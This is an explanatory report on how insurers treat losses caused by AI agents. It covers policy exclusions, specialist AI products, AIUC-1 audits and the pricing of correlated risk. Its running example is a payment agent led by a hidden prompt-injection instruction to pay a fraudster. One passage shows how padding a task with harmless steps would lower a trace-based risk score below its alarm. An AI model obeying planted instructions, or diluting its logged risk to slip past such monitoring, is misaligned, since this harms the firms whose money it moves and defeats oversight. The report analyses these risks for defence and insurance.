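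| Situation | Wholesaler | Bookkeeping firm | Developer | Wholesaler's bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm promised to pay only listed suppliers, with no cap | $0 | $136,000 | $24,000 | $0 |
| Same promise, capped at twelve months of fees | $100,000 | $36,000 | $24,000 | $0 |
| Firm promised only reasonable care, and took it | $160,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Bank ignored a written limit on new accounts and must refund the payment | $0 | $0 | $0 | $160,000 |

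The bookkeeping firm may not have $136,000, in which case the outcome in the first row would be closer to that in the second or third. If the wholesaler's own insurer paid for the loss, it would take over the wholesaler's claims through subrogation, subject to the same caps. The insurer would therefore want to read the wholesaler's contract with the firm before selling the policy.

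## AI exclusions and insurance written for AI agents

If the bookkeeping firm owes the wholesaler $136,000 because its AI agent paid a fraudster, it will probably claim on its errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, which protects businesses against claims that they did their work badly. Many E&O policies neither mention nor exclude AI, so they might pay. Insurers call this silent AI cover, and they dislike it because they never charged for the risk. Since 2025, many insurers have prepared exclusions that would end it. A smaller group sells affirmative AI cover, which expressly covers named AI losses.

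*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this with how insurers responded to hacking about twenty years ago, when they excluded data breaches from standard policies and then sold separate cyber insurance.

### The standard exclusions

The Insurance Services Office, which also drafts the standard crime form, made its generative AI exclusions available from January 2026. Insurers can choose whether to use them. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces three of them, all for general liability insurance, which a business buys in case it injures people or damages their property.

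| Form | Policy it attaches to | Cover it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations liability | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury includes harms such as defamation. All three forms apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which they define as a trained machine-learning system "with the ability to create content or responses". The definition depends on what the system can do, so an agent built on a language model would meet it even when the agent is only comparing two numbers.

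Suppose the wholesaler's agent orders valves with too low a pressure rating, and one bursts and floods a customer's warehouse. General liability insurance would normally pay the customer's claim, but the insurer could refuse if CG 40 47 is attached to the policy. The exclusion doesn't affect the $200,000 the agent sent to a stranger, because general liability insurance never covered the company's own stolen money. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that insuring against the loss of financial assets requires a separate crime policy, which most companies do not have.

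More exclusions may follow. In July 2026 the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting some for agentic AI, according to CSIS.

### W. R. Berkley's broader exclusion

The American insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a much wider exclusion for three other kinds of insurance: E&O, directors and officers (D&O), and fiduciary liability. D&O insurance covers claims against a company's leaders, and fiduciary liability insurance covers claims against people who run pension and benefit plans. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* quotes the exclusion's central phrase, "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". Policyholder Pulse, a law blog, adds that the exclusion extends to claims over a company's statements about AI and over breaches of AI laws. Carrier Management (2026) reports that it even applies when a company fails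 to notice that someone else's material came from an AI system.

The bookkeeping firm would have to pay the $136,000 itself if its E&O policy contained this exclusion. That is more than twice the $60,000 the wholesaler pays the firm each year. If the firm could not pay, the wholesaler would not recover its stolen money, even though the exclusion is in the firm's policy.

The word "alleged" could threaten coverage even for a firm that uses no AI. If a human clerk sent the payment and the wholesaler's lawyers wrongly blamed software, Berkley could try to rely on the exclusion. CSIS makes the same objection.

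Berkley did not write this exclusion for crime policies. If a crime policy used the same words, the insurer could refuse to pay for an otherwise ordinary embezzlement because the bookkeeper had used a chatbot to make her fictitious supplier's invoices look convincing. According to WTW, crime insurers have so far suggested that they would not refuse such claims.

### How much "arising out of" takes in

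A crime policy pays only for losses that result "directly" from theft or fraud, and some courts read that word strictly. The phrase "arising out of" usually requires a much looser connection. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* gives the example of a building contractor who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job without it. If the estimate contributes to a later claim, CG 40 47 could apply.

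If a policy combined the two phrases, the insurer could contest a claim by arguing both that a fraudster's message to an AI agent was too remote from the loss to cause it "directly" and that the loss arose out of AI. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes an even broader exclusion, for claims "in any way involving" the insured's actual or alleged use of generative AI. Read literally, that might exclude a claim over a contract that an employee had asked a chatbot to proofread.

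These exclusions may not apply as broadly as they are worded. ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands* points out that courts generally interpret exclusions narrowly, and that an insurer may still have to defend a lawsuit that mixes AI-related allegations with others. If the flooded customer also blamed the wholesaler's warehouse staff for ignoring a warning label, the insurer might have to pay for the wholesaler's lawyers.

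The definition of generative AI will probably cause disputes too. Lyons describes a camera system that inspects parts on a production line and wrongly passes an entire defective batch. An insurer could call each pass or fail result a "response", although few people would call the system generative.

### How far insurers have adopted the exclusions

Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in state insurance filings up to July 31, 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these records, 2,369 were in force, and every state except Minnesota had at least one.

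These figures count state-level filings, not policies that contain an exclusion. An insurer that filed the same form in thirty states would presumably appear thirty times, and a form can be in force without the insurer ever attaching it to a policy. According to CSIS, AIG obtained permission to use an exclusion but has no current plans to do so. The count also mostly omits insurers that sell outside the system of state-approved forms, so it probably misses some exclusions that are in use.

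CSIS says more than sixty property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites a news report that state regulators had approved over 80% of large insurers' requests. But Joe Lam of Verisk, the parent company of the Insurance Services Office, told Carrier Management in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting the forms he had helped write. A lawyer quoted in the same article expects rapid adoption but thinks competition could limit it, because a company that uses AI everywhere may prefer an insurer that does not exclude it.

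Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply underwriters with evidence about AI risk, says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that most companies have lost protection they assumed they had, often without notice. In the same interview, she cautions that a filed exclusion is not necessarily one that an insurer has applied. That caution is better supported than her claim about lost protection, and makes the claim hard to justify. A company should still check its renewal documents, because insurers can also remove AI losses by narrowing a definition, without adding anything labelled an AI exclusion, as Fenwick warns in *The End of 'Silent AI'?*.

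### What insurers advertise

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of this market. It lists 55 threats, such as prompt injection and deepfake fraud, and 26 insurance items: 14 affirmative AI products, six existing kinds of insurance, and six actual or expected exclusions. Three people separately judged how each item treated each threat, using AI models to help find sources, and then discussed their disagreements.

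| Insurer's apparent position | Combinations | Share of all 1,430 | Share of the 461 with any position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmatively covered | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| No public position, or not applicable | 969 | 67.8% | – |

The researchers counted about half of AI threats as covered, but a threat qualified if an insurer's product page named it, whatever the contract said. They acknowledge that this measures public claims rather than what insurers would pay, and that a study of actual policies would find considerably less cover.

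The choice of items also affects the result, since more than half were products that advertise AI cover. Each item counts equally, however many companies buy it. The Insurance Services Office exclusions, which any American insurer using its forms can adopt, count as one item. Leung and colleagues cautiously recorded them as excluding only three threats, compared with 39 for Berkley's.

The study calls crime insurance, one of the six existing kinds, an "active gray zone" because it is unclear whether AI-generated content counts as "direct" communication. According to the study, a special endorsement may cover the cost of responding to a deepfake, but recovering the money a victim sent still depends on the crime policy's wording. None of the fourteen affirmative products is a crime policy, so the study found no insurer advertising an AI version of employee theft cover.

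In a companion study, the researchers compared their list with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent threat, but only three products affirmatively covered it. Seven covered model drift, a gradual decline in accuracy as conditions change, although it did not appear among the incidents. That may partly be because drift rarely makes the news. Still, the mismatch suggests that insurers choose what to cover partly by what they can measure, and a model's accuracy is easier to measure than its exposure to fraud.

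### Whether specialist products pay for the firm's own stolen money

Three of the better-known specialist products differ in what triggers a payment and who receives it. Each limit is the most the insurer reportedly offers.

| Product | Trigger | Whose loss it pays | Limit | Tests or controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | The AI system performs worse than an agreed measure | Customers to whom the insured vendor gave a guarantee | Set for each guarantee | An agreed accuracy or error rate, with regular reporting |
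| Armilla's AI liability policy | An AI model's error or an agent's failure | People with claims against the insured | $25 million | Published lists of AI threats inform the pricing of its related warranty |
| AIUC's AI liability policy | Harm by an agent, such as false output or leaked data | People with claims against the insured | $50 million | An audit against the AIUC-1 standard |

**Munich Re**, a large German reinsurer, has offered aiSure since 2018 to back the performance guarantees that AI vendors give their customers. Suppose the developer of the wholesaler's payment agent guarantees that it will process 99.5% of invoices correctly. The agent could make 120 errors in 24,000 invoices without breaching the guarantee. The guarantee would pay out after 150 trivial errors, but not after a single error that sent $200,000 to a thief, because one error would leave the agent's accuracy above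 99.99%. The developer could promise to compensate customers for every misdirected payment, which would be closer to fidelity cover, but it would be taking on a very different risk.

**Armilla** sells insurance backed by other insurers, including Chaucer and Axis Capital. Leung and colleagues describe its main product as a liability policy, which would suit the bookkeeping firm because the wholesaler has a claim against the firm. If the wholesaler's own agent loses the wholesaler's money, nobody else has a claim, so a pure liability policy pays nothing. CSIS describes Armilla's cover more broadly, as including AI "underperformance". The wholesaler would need to check whether the policy also covers the wholesaler's own losses and, if so, whether that includes stolen money.

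The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (**AIUC**) launched publicly in July 2025. Goldman (2025) reports in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that AIUC's insurance covers both vendors and their customers when an agent causes harm. The examples are a sales agent that exposes personal data and a financial assistant that misquotes tax information, neither of which resembles theft of money.

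A developer's AIUC policy may be worth less to the wholesaler or the bookkeeping firm than they would expect from its $50 million limit. Liability insurance normally pays only what the insured legally owes, so the $24,000 cap in the developer's contract would still limit the firm's claim under that contract. Removing the cap would help the firm more than raising the policy's limit would.

**Harbor**, a San Francisco company, entered the market in October 2026 with $10 million in funding, according to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026). It plans to monitor all of a company's AI agents, block bad actions and back the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). This is closer to what the wholesaler needs, because Harbor's customers are the companies that use the agents.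 Whether it would cover stolen money depends on the contract. Fifty losses of $200,000 would use up Harbor's entire funding even if it spent nothing on salaries, so it would need a larger insurer behind it to take on many customers.

Other AI insurance products have the same gap. Testudo, which began selling AI insurance in January 2026, requires a lawsuit to trigger its cover, and the wholesaler cannot sue itself over its own loss. AXA XL, a large commercial insurer, has added AI cover to its cyber policy, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models. CSIS notes that this excludes users of services such as ChatGPT, so it would probably also exclude a wholesaler that rents its agent. To cover theft of its own money, the wholesaler would do better to ask its crime insurer for an endorsement that covers the agent.

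### The lack of a claims record

Lawyers expect disputes over the exclusions, but Carrier Management reported in July that no leading case showed how courts would interpret them. The first cases might arise under D&O and E&O policies. None of the affirmative products has a published record of how its losses developed over time, according to Leung and colleagues. Through early December 2026, no insurer appears to have publicly reported paying a claim for money that an AI agent sent to a thief.

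This makes it hard to test the industry's claims about itself. An AIUC report, co-authored with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover that nobody had priced. The figure could be right, but AIUC benefits if companies and insurers believe it. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, has predicted a $500 billion market for AI agent liability insurance by 2030, which would make it larger than cyber insurance. Only a handful of specialist products are now on sale, which provides little support for that forecast.

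A small number of public claims would not prove that agents are safe. Companies may quietly absorb losses, particularly losses they know their insurance does not cover, and insurers settle many claims in private.

### How AIUC-1 certification works

AIUC combines its insurance with a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. As Goldman describes it, the process has three parts:

1. The standard sets out what a safe agent should have. It draws on existing sources, including NIST's framework for managing AI risk, the EU AI Act and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It then adds safeguards specific to agents that an auditor can check.
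2. Independent auditors try to make the agent fail, for instance by getting it to invent information, leak data or act dangerously.
3. AIUC prices the insurance according to how safe the agent appears. A vendor that passes could get better terms, and can show the certificate to cautious customers.

Kvist compares the standard to SOC 2, a widely used certification for data security, and the discount to the one drivers get for having airbags.

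An insurer could learn much more from an audit of this kind than from an application form. But much of the risk depends on how the customer sets up the agent. A certified payment agent with no daily spending cap and access to a manager's password could still empty the wholesaler's account. The developer might also replace the underlying model after the audit, in which case the results would describe an agent the wholesaler no longer uses.

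AIUC has mixed incentives. Leung and colleagues classify it as a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies while other insurers usually carry most of the risk. AIUC would like many vendors to pass, because they are its customers. If certified agents caused heavy losses, the insurers behind AIUC might withdraw, but that could take years. Companies relying on the certificate therefore have reason to ask who pays the auditor and how many agents fail.

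### Whether insurers can make firms use good controls

Early surety companies refused to bond employees unless the employer kept proper accounts. AIUC and its supporters hope AI insurers will exert similar pressure. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) argues that an insurer profits from preventing losses and can learn from many customers at once. Trout points to workers' compensation. After American states made employers clearly liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers' inspectors and safety engineers helped halve injury rates between 1926 and 1945. Trout works for AIUC, but says the research came before that job and that the company did not fund it.

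Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, consider cyber insurance a better but discouraging comparison. In 2012 the US government hoped cyber insurers would identify the best security measures and reward companies for adopting them. Instead, most insurers set prices by a company's revenue and industry. They relied on questionnaires, which can reveal whether a company encrypts its data but not whether it does so properly. They had poor data on attacks, and attackers kept changing their methods. Insurers did not expect the jump in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020.

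Basing premiums on revenue can remove a business's financial reason to buy a control that prevents more in losses than it costs. The $20,000 check, for example, would prevent losses of $200,000 each that average $30,000 a year. If the wholesaler had to buy the check itself and had insurance for losses above a $25,000 deductible, the insurer would save $26,250 of that $30,000. With an unchanged premium, the wholesaler would spend $20,000 to save the remaining $3,750. The check would be worth buying if the insurer passed its savings on through a lower premium.

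Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on requiring certain controls, such as multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password. Tech Policy Press also partly credits insurers' worries for the spread of this control. But requiring a control is weaker evidence of improvement than a fall in losses. Schwarcz and Wolff observe that a company may require multi-factor authentication but forget to turn it on for some old accounts.

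Trout also argues that even crude prices can help if they rise with activity. A premium based on how much money the wholesaler's agents can move would encourage the wholesaler to set lower payment limits, even if the insurer knew nothing about the model. This seems right, but such a premium would do little to encourage better protection against prompt injection.

Cyber insurers cannot simply reuse their existing requirements for AI agents. Hinton reports that Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents and judged that standard cyber controls would not have helped in 329 of them (92%) and would have helped only partly in the other 28. The 92% figure may be too high for payment fraud, because Kenneally's company sells an alternative and her sample includes harms such as discrimination. Even so, a login check does not stop an agent that logs in properly and pays the wrong person.

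Leung and colleagues found no product that explicitly covered or excluded the lethal trifecta, the three abilities that Willison warns against combining in one agent. They suggest that insurers examine how a company has set up its agents before deciding whether to cover them. Checking the setup for payments is a much smaller job than assessing a large company's entire computer network, which Schwarcz and Wolff say cyber insurers struggled to do. The insurer could ask the wholesaler's bank to confirm its payment limits and could test the agent with doctored invoices.

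Competition could still discourage insurers from doing even this much, since a rival might offer the same cover with fewer questions. Cost also limits how much an insurer can check. If the wholesaler's premium were $5,000, an insurer could hardly spend $3,000 on a test with doctored invoices, but it could afford to read a letter from the bank.

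## Pricing the risk when many firms run the same model

According to Werner and Modlin's actuarial textbook, a premium should cover an insurer's expected claims and expenses, plus its target profit. Insurers can estimate claims for theft by staff from decades of records, but they have hardly any records for AI agents, and one flaw in a shared model could cause claims at many firms at once.

### How insurers price cover for staff

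The Insurance Services Office (ISO) publishes a formula that American insurers can use as a starting point. The formula counts "ratable" employees, meaning every officer, everyone who handles money or other property or keeps records of it, and 1% of most other staff. A firm's 300 cleaners would count as three people.

ISO's *Crime Data with Applications to Ratemaking* (2018) calculates the price of coverage with a $145,000 limit and a $5,000 deductible for a bus company with 20 ratable employees and five additional premises.

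1. The insurer looks up the "exposure units" for 20 employees and five premises at $150,000, the sum of the limit and the deductible. They come to 850.
2. It subtracts 182.75 units because the company bears the first $5,000 of a loss.
3. It multiplies the remaining 667.25 units by $1.096, the rate for this type of business, and gets $731.

The $731 is a loss cost, the part of the price based on claims. Each insurer then applies its own multiplier. FMIC's *Crime Coverage* (2020), one insurer's pricing rules, sets it at 3.00, which would make the premium $2,193.

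The example leaves out whether the bus company requires a second signature or has had thefts before, but underwriters can account for both separately. In *Towards Statistically Based Fidelity Rates*, Sykes proposed adjusting premiums for past claims if an employer was large enough for its record to be informative. Sykes also thought insurers should classify employees by how much money or stock they could reach and, perhaps more importantly, by whether access to the books let them hide a theft.

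At the time, insurers set fidelity bond prices mostly by judgement. Sykes examined 9,492 losses, mostly from claims dated 1954 to 1957, and found that 78% were below $1,000. But bonds with a $1,000 limit would have covered only 27.5% of the money lost, because a few large thefts accounted for much of the total.

Recent claims look low compared with premiums. In 2025, the six largest fidelity insurers in South Dakota earned about $2.2 million in premiums and had losses of about $240,000, or 11% of premiums, according to the South Dakota Department of Labor and Regulation. Two of the six had negative losses, presumably because they recovered money or lowered their estimates for old claims. One year in one small state is weak evidence, but ISO also cut its national loss costs for employee theft by 20% in 2018, after several years of reviews that indicated decreases. Nationally, fidelity insurers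 have paid more than $5.7 billion in losses since 2010, according to their trade association, SFAA.

A rough formula is good enough for insurers partly because thefts at different firms are mostly unrelated. A bookkeeper in Ohio who steals by inventing a supplier doesn't make a bookkeeper in Texas more likely to do the same. So an insurer with 10,000 customers can predict its total claims fairly well without knowing which customers will make them.

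### What is missing for an agent

Headcount is the easiest input to rule out. At $150,000, the ISO table gives 318.75 exposure units for up to five employees and 12,112.5 for 3,000. If an insurer counted each copy of an agent as an employee, 3,000 copies would cost 38 times as much to insure as three, even if all 3,000 shared one daily payment limit.

Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, would instead base the price on what the agent is authorized to do, which systems it can change and whose approval it needs. The same model is a modest risk when it drafts emails under supervision and a much bigger one when it makes payments. This is close to Sykes's idea of classifying staff by their access, which is probably the part of the old formula that carries over best to AI agents.

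Claims history is harder to replace. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li, an actuary at the insurer Amerisure, argues that agents are hard to price because they leave a thin audit trail and may behave differently each time. Even a good claims record can become outdated as soon as the model is updated. In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively agreeable, then reversed it about a week later. A similar update to a payments agent might make it more likely to accept new bank details from a stranger. ISO reviews its crime loss costs only every two years, so they could lag behind such a change.

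Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a plan led by the AI insurance company AIUC, would use tests of the agent to make up for the missing claims. Their formula is roughly:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × adjustments) / (1 − profit margin)

The adjustments reflect the system's design, the customer's industry and accumulation risk, the chance that one cause produces many claims. Estimates of severity and probability can come partly from tests that deliberately attack the agent and from simulations of its normal work.

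With the invented attack rate used earlier, the plumbing wholesaler would average 0.0204 losses a year with its telephone checks in place. If each loss cost the insurer $175,000, expected claims would be $3,570 a year. Adding 50% for accumulation risk and a profit margin of 10% of the premium gives an annual premium of $5,950. If a model update doubled the attackers' success rate, the premium should rise to $11,900, but the insurer might keep collecting the old one until renewal.

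A test can also give a badly wrong probability if it puts the agent in situations that rarely arise in real use, as Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident did.

### Pricing an agent from its logs

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose pricing individual tasks from the agent's trace, a log of its tool calls and messages. In one of their examples, a coding agent repairs a program and then updates a company's live database, with $29,200 at stake. The calculation works as follows:

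1. Software sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, deleting or making a payment.
2. It scores each action on how hard it is to reverse, how much it could affect, how uncertain the agent was, when it happened and how clearly the log would tie the agent to any harm. The first score multiplies the others, so simply reading a file scores zero. The database update scores 0.621.
3. It combines the scores into a single risk score, R, with 60% of the weight on the average action and 40% on the riskiest ones. Here R is 0.29.
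4. It converts R into a probability of loss, 1/(1 + e^(3 − 6R)), which is about 22%.
5. It multiplies this by the amount at stake, which gives an expected loss of $6,453. Under an actual policy, the deductible, the limit and any doubt about what caused the loss would reduce the claim.

The premium is the expected loss plus 5%, a $50 administrative charge and 30% of the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes. That comes to $12,324.

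Few companies would pay $12,324 to insure $29,200 on a single ten-step task. More usefully, the system can stop the agent just before it updates the database and ask an engineer for a review, which Xu and colleagues price at $80. Even if the review prevented one such loss in ten, it would save an average of $645.

#### How well the prices performed

Since no insurer had a body of settled claims for AI agents, Xu and colleagues simulated 25,000 tasks. Charging every customer the same price missed the expected loss by an average of $17,700, while pricing from traces of the agent's actions missed it by $569. This improvement is much less impressive than it looks, because the traces were bound to predict the expected loss well. The simulation gave each task a hidden probability of failure and used it both to generate the agent's actions, with some random noise, and to calculate the expected loss.

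Real traces were less informative. On 5,000 logs from coding agents, the method scored a failed task as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 68% for a neural network. Failing a coding task also isn't the same as causing an insured loss.

In another test, on 1,000 real coding logs, reviewing the 19% of tasks that the method selected cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. But Xu and colleagues set the dollar losses using their own rules. An expert review left 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which suggests that the rules are sensible, but they acknowledge that it doesn't show the dollar amounts are right.

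Better information also didn't make the simulated insurer safe. With the 30% charge for bad outcomes, premiums covered claims and costs in only 24% of trials, not counting any capital the insurer held. Raising the charge to 100% increased that share to 80%, but then only about half of the simulated deployments were still worth insuring, or about two-thirds with the best use of reviews.

#### Attackers who adapt

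Xu and colleagues varied their assumptions at random 500 times but did not test the method against a fraudster who knows how it works. Suppose a hidden instruction makes an agent send a payment that scores 0.62, and the agent's other actions are all harmless reading. In a five-step task, the formula estimates a 26% chance of loss. If the fraudster also tells the agent to read more pages first, so that the task takes 100 steps, the estimate falls to 5%, below the 15% that sets off the alarm in the database example. The estimate falls because the formula averages the riskiest fifth of the actions, which is now 20 actions, 19 of them harmless.

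An insurer could fix this by scoring the riskiest action separately. A harder problem is that a payment to a thief would score about the same as a payment to a supplier, because both are hard to reverse and clearly the agent's doing. A trace can show how much damage an agent is in a position to do, but this method would probably miss a competent fraudster. The proposed policy would exclude losses from prompt injection unless the customer had followed specified controls and the provider had accepted the remaining risk by contract, so it largely avoids having to price that risk.

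The method may work better for accidents caused by agents with narrow jobs. Xu and colleagues prove that the number of comparable logs an insurer needs grows with the variety of tasks the agent can do, and conclude that an insurer cannot price a general-purpose agent this way. Their proof assumes that tasks are independent and that the risk stays constant. A fraudster who sends the same successful message to every customer violates the first assumption, and a model update violates the second.

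### What correlation does to an insurer

Suppose an insurer covers N firms, each with a probability q of losing L dollars in a year. Let r be the correlation between any two firms' losses. The variance of the average loss per firm is:

Variance = L²q(1 − q)[1/N + r(1 − 1/N)]

L²q(1 − q) is the variance of one firm's loss. Inside the brackets, 1/N reflects each firm's separate bad luck, which matters less as the insurer adds customers. The other term reflects firms losing money together. It approaches r as N grows, so adding customers doesn't eliminate it.

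If q is 1% and L is $1 million, the expected loss is $10,000 per firm whatever the correlation. The table shows the standard deviation of the average loss, a measure of how far it typically differs from $10,000.

| Number of firms | r = 0 | r = 0.001 | r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $9,950 | $10,430 | $24,270 |
| 10,000 | $995 | $3,300 | $22,270 |
| 1,000,000 | $99 | $3,150 | $22,250 |

With 10,000 firms, the insurer expects $100 million in claims. The standard deviation of that total is about $10 million if losses are independent, and $223 million if the correlation r between any two firms' losses is 0.05. With that correlation, insuring a million firms instead of 10,000 would barely reduce the uncertainty per firm.

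These losses may also not appear for many years. Suppose that in 99 years out of 100, about 0.78% of the firms lose $1 million each, but in the other year a flaw in a shared model raises this to 23%. The long-run average is still 1%, and r is 0.05. If the insurer charges each firm $10,000, it collects $100 million a year and usually pays out about $78 million. In the bad year it pays $2.3 billion. An insurer with twenty years of records would have an 82% chance of never having seen a bad year, and might well decide that its prices were too high.

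To survive the bad year, the insurer would need about $2.2 billion on top of that year's premiums. If holding this capital cost 8% a year, each firm's share would be about $17,700, which is more than its expected loss. Adding customers would not help, because each new one would add to the bad year's claims. Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

Nobody has the claims data to estimate r for AI agents. The market's concentration is worrying, since three developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Many firms also share cloud providers and payment software, and a single court ruling could make thousands of them liable at once.

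Trout and colleagues think this risk is currently low or manageable because developers fix flaws quickly and most companies that build agents keep a backup model from another developer. A backup helps during an outage, but it cannot recover a payment. Different developers' models also tend to make the same mistakes, and attacks that work on one often work on others.

### Ways to limit a shared loss

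An insurer can cap its exposure to any one model. If the insurer in the example divided its 10,000 customers equally among three models with unrelated flaws, the standard deviation would fall from $22,270 to about $12,900. A year with a flaw in one model would cost about $820 million instead of $2.3 billion, though such years would be about three times as frequent. The benefit would be smaller if the models shared weaknesses.

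The insurer would also need to know which model each customer uses. Xu and colleagues suggest that a major model upgrade should trigger a new assessment or a new premium. That seems necessary, but it could tempt a firm to delay an upgrade that fixes a security flaw.

**Exclusions for widespread events.** Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude, for now, losses caused by failures at the companies that supply the models. In the example, excluding every loss in the bad year would lower expected claims by only 23%, to about $7,700 per firm, but would remove almost all the need for extra capital. The insurance would be much cheaper, but firms would have no cover in the year they were most likely to need it. Such an exclusion could also be hard to apply. If an agent obeys a hidden instruction, the insurer may blame the model while the customer blames its own settings, and without detailed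 logs neither could prove the cause.

**Reinsurance**, or insurance for insurers, could cover the bad year. Zhu recommends two kinds while claims data are scarce. Under a quota share, the reinsurer takes a fixed percentage of the premiums and claims. Under aggregate cover, it pays once the year's total claims pass an agreed amount. With that amount set at $200 million, the reinsurer would owe about $2.1 billion in the bad year. The reinsurer could balance this risk against hurricanes and earthquakes, which are unrelated to AI models, but not against the risk from other AI insurers whose customers use the same model.

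Insurers can also sell catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster happens. Buyers put up the full amount in advance, which makes the bonds expensive. The bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover. Buyers would also know much less about a model's flaws than its developer does.

Trout and colleagues suggest that the leading AI developers could form a mutual insurer to cover their catastrophic losses. Each would have a reason to check the others' safety work. But a pool with so few members can't spread risk widely, and one disaster might damage them all. Even a pool of 10,000 wholesalers would be subject to the same variance formula as an insurer if they all used the same model.

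### AIUC's plan for billions in cover

Trout and colleagues say that by 2030 a large company could buy billions of dollars of insurance that expressly covers AI agents, by combining policies from several insurers. Policy limits are now in the tens of millions of dollars. The forecast depends on insurers sharing incident data, agreeing on policy definitions and safety standards, testing agents repeatedly and obtaining usage data from model developers. They concede that insurers have usually kept data on new risks to themselves, hoping to price those risks better than their rivals.

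AIUC has an interest in this forecast, because it sells such insurance and part of the plan is for insurers to recognise standards like AIUC's. Four of the authors work there, and others work for Anthropic, OpenAI, the broker Aon, and the insurers QBE and Generali. They may not all endorse every claim.

Part of the case for optimism is an AIUC estimate that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, though according to the plan, the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. The rate fell only because use grew even faster than incidents, which roughly doubled each year. Since insurers pay for incidents, the lower rate helps them only if their premiums rise with use, as Trout and colleagues recommend. Trout and colleagues also expect the worst incidents to become more expensive.

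The forecast is hard to reconcile with so many companies relying on the same few models. If 100 companies each had $1 billion of cover and a shared flaw caused 23% of them to claim the full amount, insurers would owe $23 billion. Trout and colleagues say losses in the low tens of billions would strain the private market. Insurers could reduce the strain by excluding failures by model suppliers, but a company with $1 billion of cover might then have none for a flaw in the model itself.

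#### The nuclear precedent

For larger disasters, Trout and colleagues look to the US Price-Anderson Act, which divides the cost of a nuclear accident into three layers. Insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the third layer. Trout and colleagues argue that this gave insurers the confidence to enter the market while keeping power companies accountable. Nuclear insurers have also used engineers' safety reports to vary premiums by up to about 40%.

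A nuclear plant is much easier to inspect than an AI agent because it stays in one place and changes slowly. An agent's model may change several times a year, and fraudsters are looking for its weaknesses. It is still unclear who is liable for what an agent does. Trout and colleagues suggest that a law could make one party responsible for certain catastrophic harms, but someone would have to decide whether that should be the developer or the deployer.

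The financial record of nuclear insurance is weaker evidence than it seems. Trout and colleagues say that insurers were rating nuclear incidents accurately by the 1970s, and that Price-Anderson has brought the government a modest net income. But insurance against a very rare disaster usually makes money until the disaster happens. In the example with 10,000 firms, an insurer that charged each firm only $8,000 would normally make a profit in 99 years out of 100, although it needed $10,000 per firm to cover its average claims.

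Public backstops can also encourage carelessness. Trout and colleagues cite evidence of this from the US terrorism insurance programme, which they call a straight subsidy. They would prefer the government to demand security measures, and perhaps premiums, in return for its backing. They reserve this backing mainly for disasters costing more than about $50 billion, such as AI-enabled bioterrorism. The $2.3 billion bad year is far below that level, so asking taxpayers to insure misdirected payments would be hard to justify.
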